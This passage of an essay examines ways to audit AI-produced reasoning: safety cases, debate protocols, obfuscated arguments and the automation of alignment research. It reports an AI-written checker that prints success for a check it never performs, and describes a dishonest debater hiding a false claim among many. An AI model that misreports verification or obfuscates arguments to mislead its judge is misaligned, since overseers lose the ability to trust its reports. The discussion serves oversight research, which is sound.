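Safety engineers have long had to defend such rules. In several industries, the operator of a dangerous facility, such as a nuclear plant or an oil platform, has to give the regulator a safety case, a structured argument that the facility is acceptably safe. One common format has three parts. A *claim* is a statement to be accepted, *evidence* is the test results, analyses or records offered to support it, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. A large claim usually rests on smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

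Claim B of the TabPFN paper would look like this:

```
CLAIM: No internal signal beats methods that ignore the internals.
  ARGUMENT: If every plausible signal fails a fair test, none will work.
    SUBCLAIM 1: The agent tested every plausible signal.
      EVIDENCE: none
    SUBCLAIM 2: The tests were fair.
      EVIDENCE: experiments, mostly on artificial changes
```

Subclaim 1 has its own line here, with no support listed under it, whereas a reader of ordinary prose could miss it when going from the experiments to the conclusion.

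The safety case format doesn't ensure that people fill it in honestly. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that it had missed the main dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who already believe a safety case's top claim tend to look for evidence that supports it, and the format has many places to include such evidence.

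AI systems can now produce such structures themselves. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that an AI system should give every answer with evidence others can check independently, such as a formal proof in mathematics or a map of the opposing arguments in law. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mapped 164 pages of legal briefs on whether a disability-rights campaigner could sue a hotel over its booking website when she never intended to stay there. It found 40 arguments, 52 places where one attacked another and 40 where one supported another. It then wrote a program to check the map.

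The program tests that every link connects two arguments in the file. It also reports that the arguments are in a consistent chronological order, but the code printed in the paper doesn't test this. It reads the label of each brief and prints a success message whatever the label is, so this check cannot fail. The program lists two of the briefs in the wrong order, yet a person who ran it would see only ticks. The model also wrote that a well-formed map can still be wrong about the law.

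### How well reviewers spot unsupported conclusions

Experiments on people who review safety cases are scarce, so the best evidence comes from scientific peer review. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious paper with deliberate errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% did not realise that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. The reviewers were experienced and were reading a short paper in their own field, but they may have been less careful than an auditor whose only task was to find such faults.

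Reviewers also disagree with one another. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and repeating the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Some of the disagreement reflects taste rather than missed errors, but it still suggests that acceptance by one set of reviewers is fairly weak evidence that a paper's conclusions follow. This is partly why Kirgis and colleagues turned to the original authors.

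The TabPFN example makes it plausible that reviewers find more faulty inferences when someone sets out the claims, arguments and evidence for them. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same faults in a prose report and a structured one, then comparing how many faults reviewers find in each.

### Debate

Some arguments are too long for anyone to audit in full. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a judge decides only the narrow point on which they finally disagree.

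Suppose the conclusion of a report depends on two claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels, which puts more than a million claims at the bottom. If every step is valid and the conclusion is false, at least one of the two claims just below it must be false, and a good critic can point to one. The critic then picks out a false claim below that one, and so on. After 20 rounds the debate has reached a single claim at the bottom, which the judge can check. If the conclusion and all the claims under it are true, the critic will not find a false claim to show the judge.

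The main theoretical result compares debate with a single adviser in terms of computational complexity. A judge with limited time who reads one adviser's argument can settle questions in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have a short proof that is quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including who wins from a given position in many board games. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

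The result assumes that each debater wants only to win, that the judge always gets the final point right, and that the debaters can find the best move however much computation it takes. The last assumption is the least realistic. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises later work on debates where the debaters also have limited computing power.

A dishonest debater can exploit that limit by breaking an easy question into 100 hard claims, one of them false, so that its opponent can't tell which. The opponent may know that the argument is wrong and still have only a 1% chance of identifying the false claim. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

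*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks the question into claims, and its opponent, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability. It might give each of the 100 claims 99%. To continue, the prover must choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover also doesn't know where the flaw is, it has no good choice.

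The method works fully only for arguments that are *stable*, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. The argument with 100 claims is not stable. If all the claims are true and the estimator gives each of them 99% and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets only about 37%, although no estimate is off by more than one percentage point. At 99.9% each, it would get 90%. An honest prover could therefore lose with a good conclusion, because the judge can't detect such small errors, and would have to look for an argument with fewer steps or with several independent lines of support. According to the paper, an honest estimator can still win against any incorrect argument, whether or not it is stable.

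These results describe ideal play, which a trained model may not achieve. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, is one of the best-known experiments. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while two models that could read them argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it, and model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time.

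These are large gains, though the models are now old and the task suits debate well. The debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so a single sentence often settled the question. In a debate about the TabPFN paper, no quotation would settle whether the agent had tried every plausible signal. The judge would need to know the field, or someone would have to run more experiments.

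### Arguments with no agreed standard

For some questions, more experiments wouldn't help either. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, is an example. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already made its choice.

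Suppose it is right 99% of the time. An argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so can expect $990,000 on average, while people who take both can expect $11,000. An argument for taking both is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case taking both gives you $1,000 more.

An AI system could defend either answer to Newcomb's problem with a valid argument and correct arithmetic. The arguments differ in one premise, which is whether to judge an act by what it indicates about the predictor's choice or only by what it causes. Playing the game many times wouldn't settle this, because people who take both boxes already agree that those who take one will end up richer. They think the predictor is rewarding irrationality. A debate would lead the judge quickly to the disputed premise, but philosophers haven't resolved that dispute in more than 50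 years.

People who want to use AI systems to research AI safety now need to know whether the systems can be trusted with questions like this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They expect AI research on such tasks to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. One of their examples is deciding what to measure. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests. Whether that is a good enough substitute is partly a conceptual question.

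The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he distinguishes research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods from what he calls conceptual alignment research. He would automate much of the first kind and use the results to help automate the second safely. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this if people learn to evaluate the work adequately.

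Carlsmith's plan depends on how cleanly empirical research can be separated from conceptual research. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress far more than Carlsmith allows. Carlsmith answers this sort of objection by saying that scientists do have to interpret their tests, but get plenty of feedback from the tests as they do. The objection has some force, since the TabPFN agent had its experimental results and still misjudged what they established. But it also supports Carlsmith a little. If ordinary science is full of conceptual judgments, people already have a lot of practice evaluating them, and Nguyen did find the agent's mistake.

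Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, doubts that philosophy will be so manageable. He has written that we seem to understand how science arrives at knowledge much better than how philosophy does. If nobody can say what makes philosophical reasoning good, it is hard to train a model to do it or to check whether the training worked. The title of his post *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* compares the problem to image generators that drew otherwise convincing people with the wrong number of fingers, though that error is much easier to spot than bad philosophical reasoning.

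In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the interviewee discusses whether the philosophical competence of AI systems will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, maths and science. He is quite uncertain whether things will go badly, and thinks this much uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. One is that philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI systems could make progress quickly. This is true, but scientists also use laboratories to find out when an attractive idea is wrong. Another is that very capable AI systems could devise clever ways to produce philosophically competent ones. This seems to assume that someone could recognise a philosophically competent system.

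The third reason is the strongest. Humans know some things about philosophy, and an AI system could presumably imitate whatever allows them to know these things. Dai's worry then becomes whom to imitate. A commenter on his post observes that ChatGPT writes like an analytic philosopher, which the commenter's friends in the continental tradition dislike, and asks how anyone choosing texts to train a philosophical AI would deal with philosophers' disagreement about what philosophy is. A model trained on one school's judgments would probably learn to satisfy graders from that school, much as a prover learns to satisfy its grader.

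Such arguments are still worth auditing. An audit can catch an invalid step, a word that changes meaning partway through, or a conflict with something the system said earlier. It can also identify the premise that experts dispute. For Newcomb's problem, the auditor might record that you should take one box if an act should be judged by what it indicates, that this premise is disputed, and that no test of it is known.
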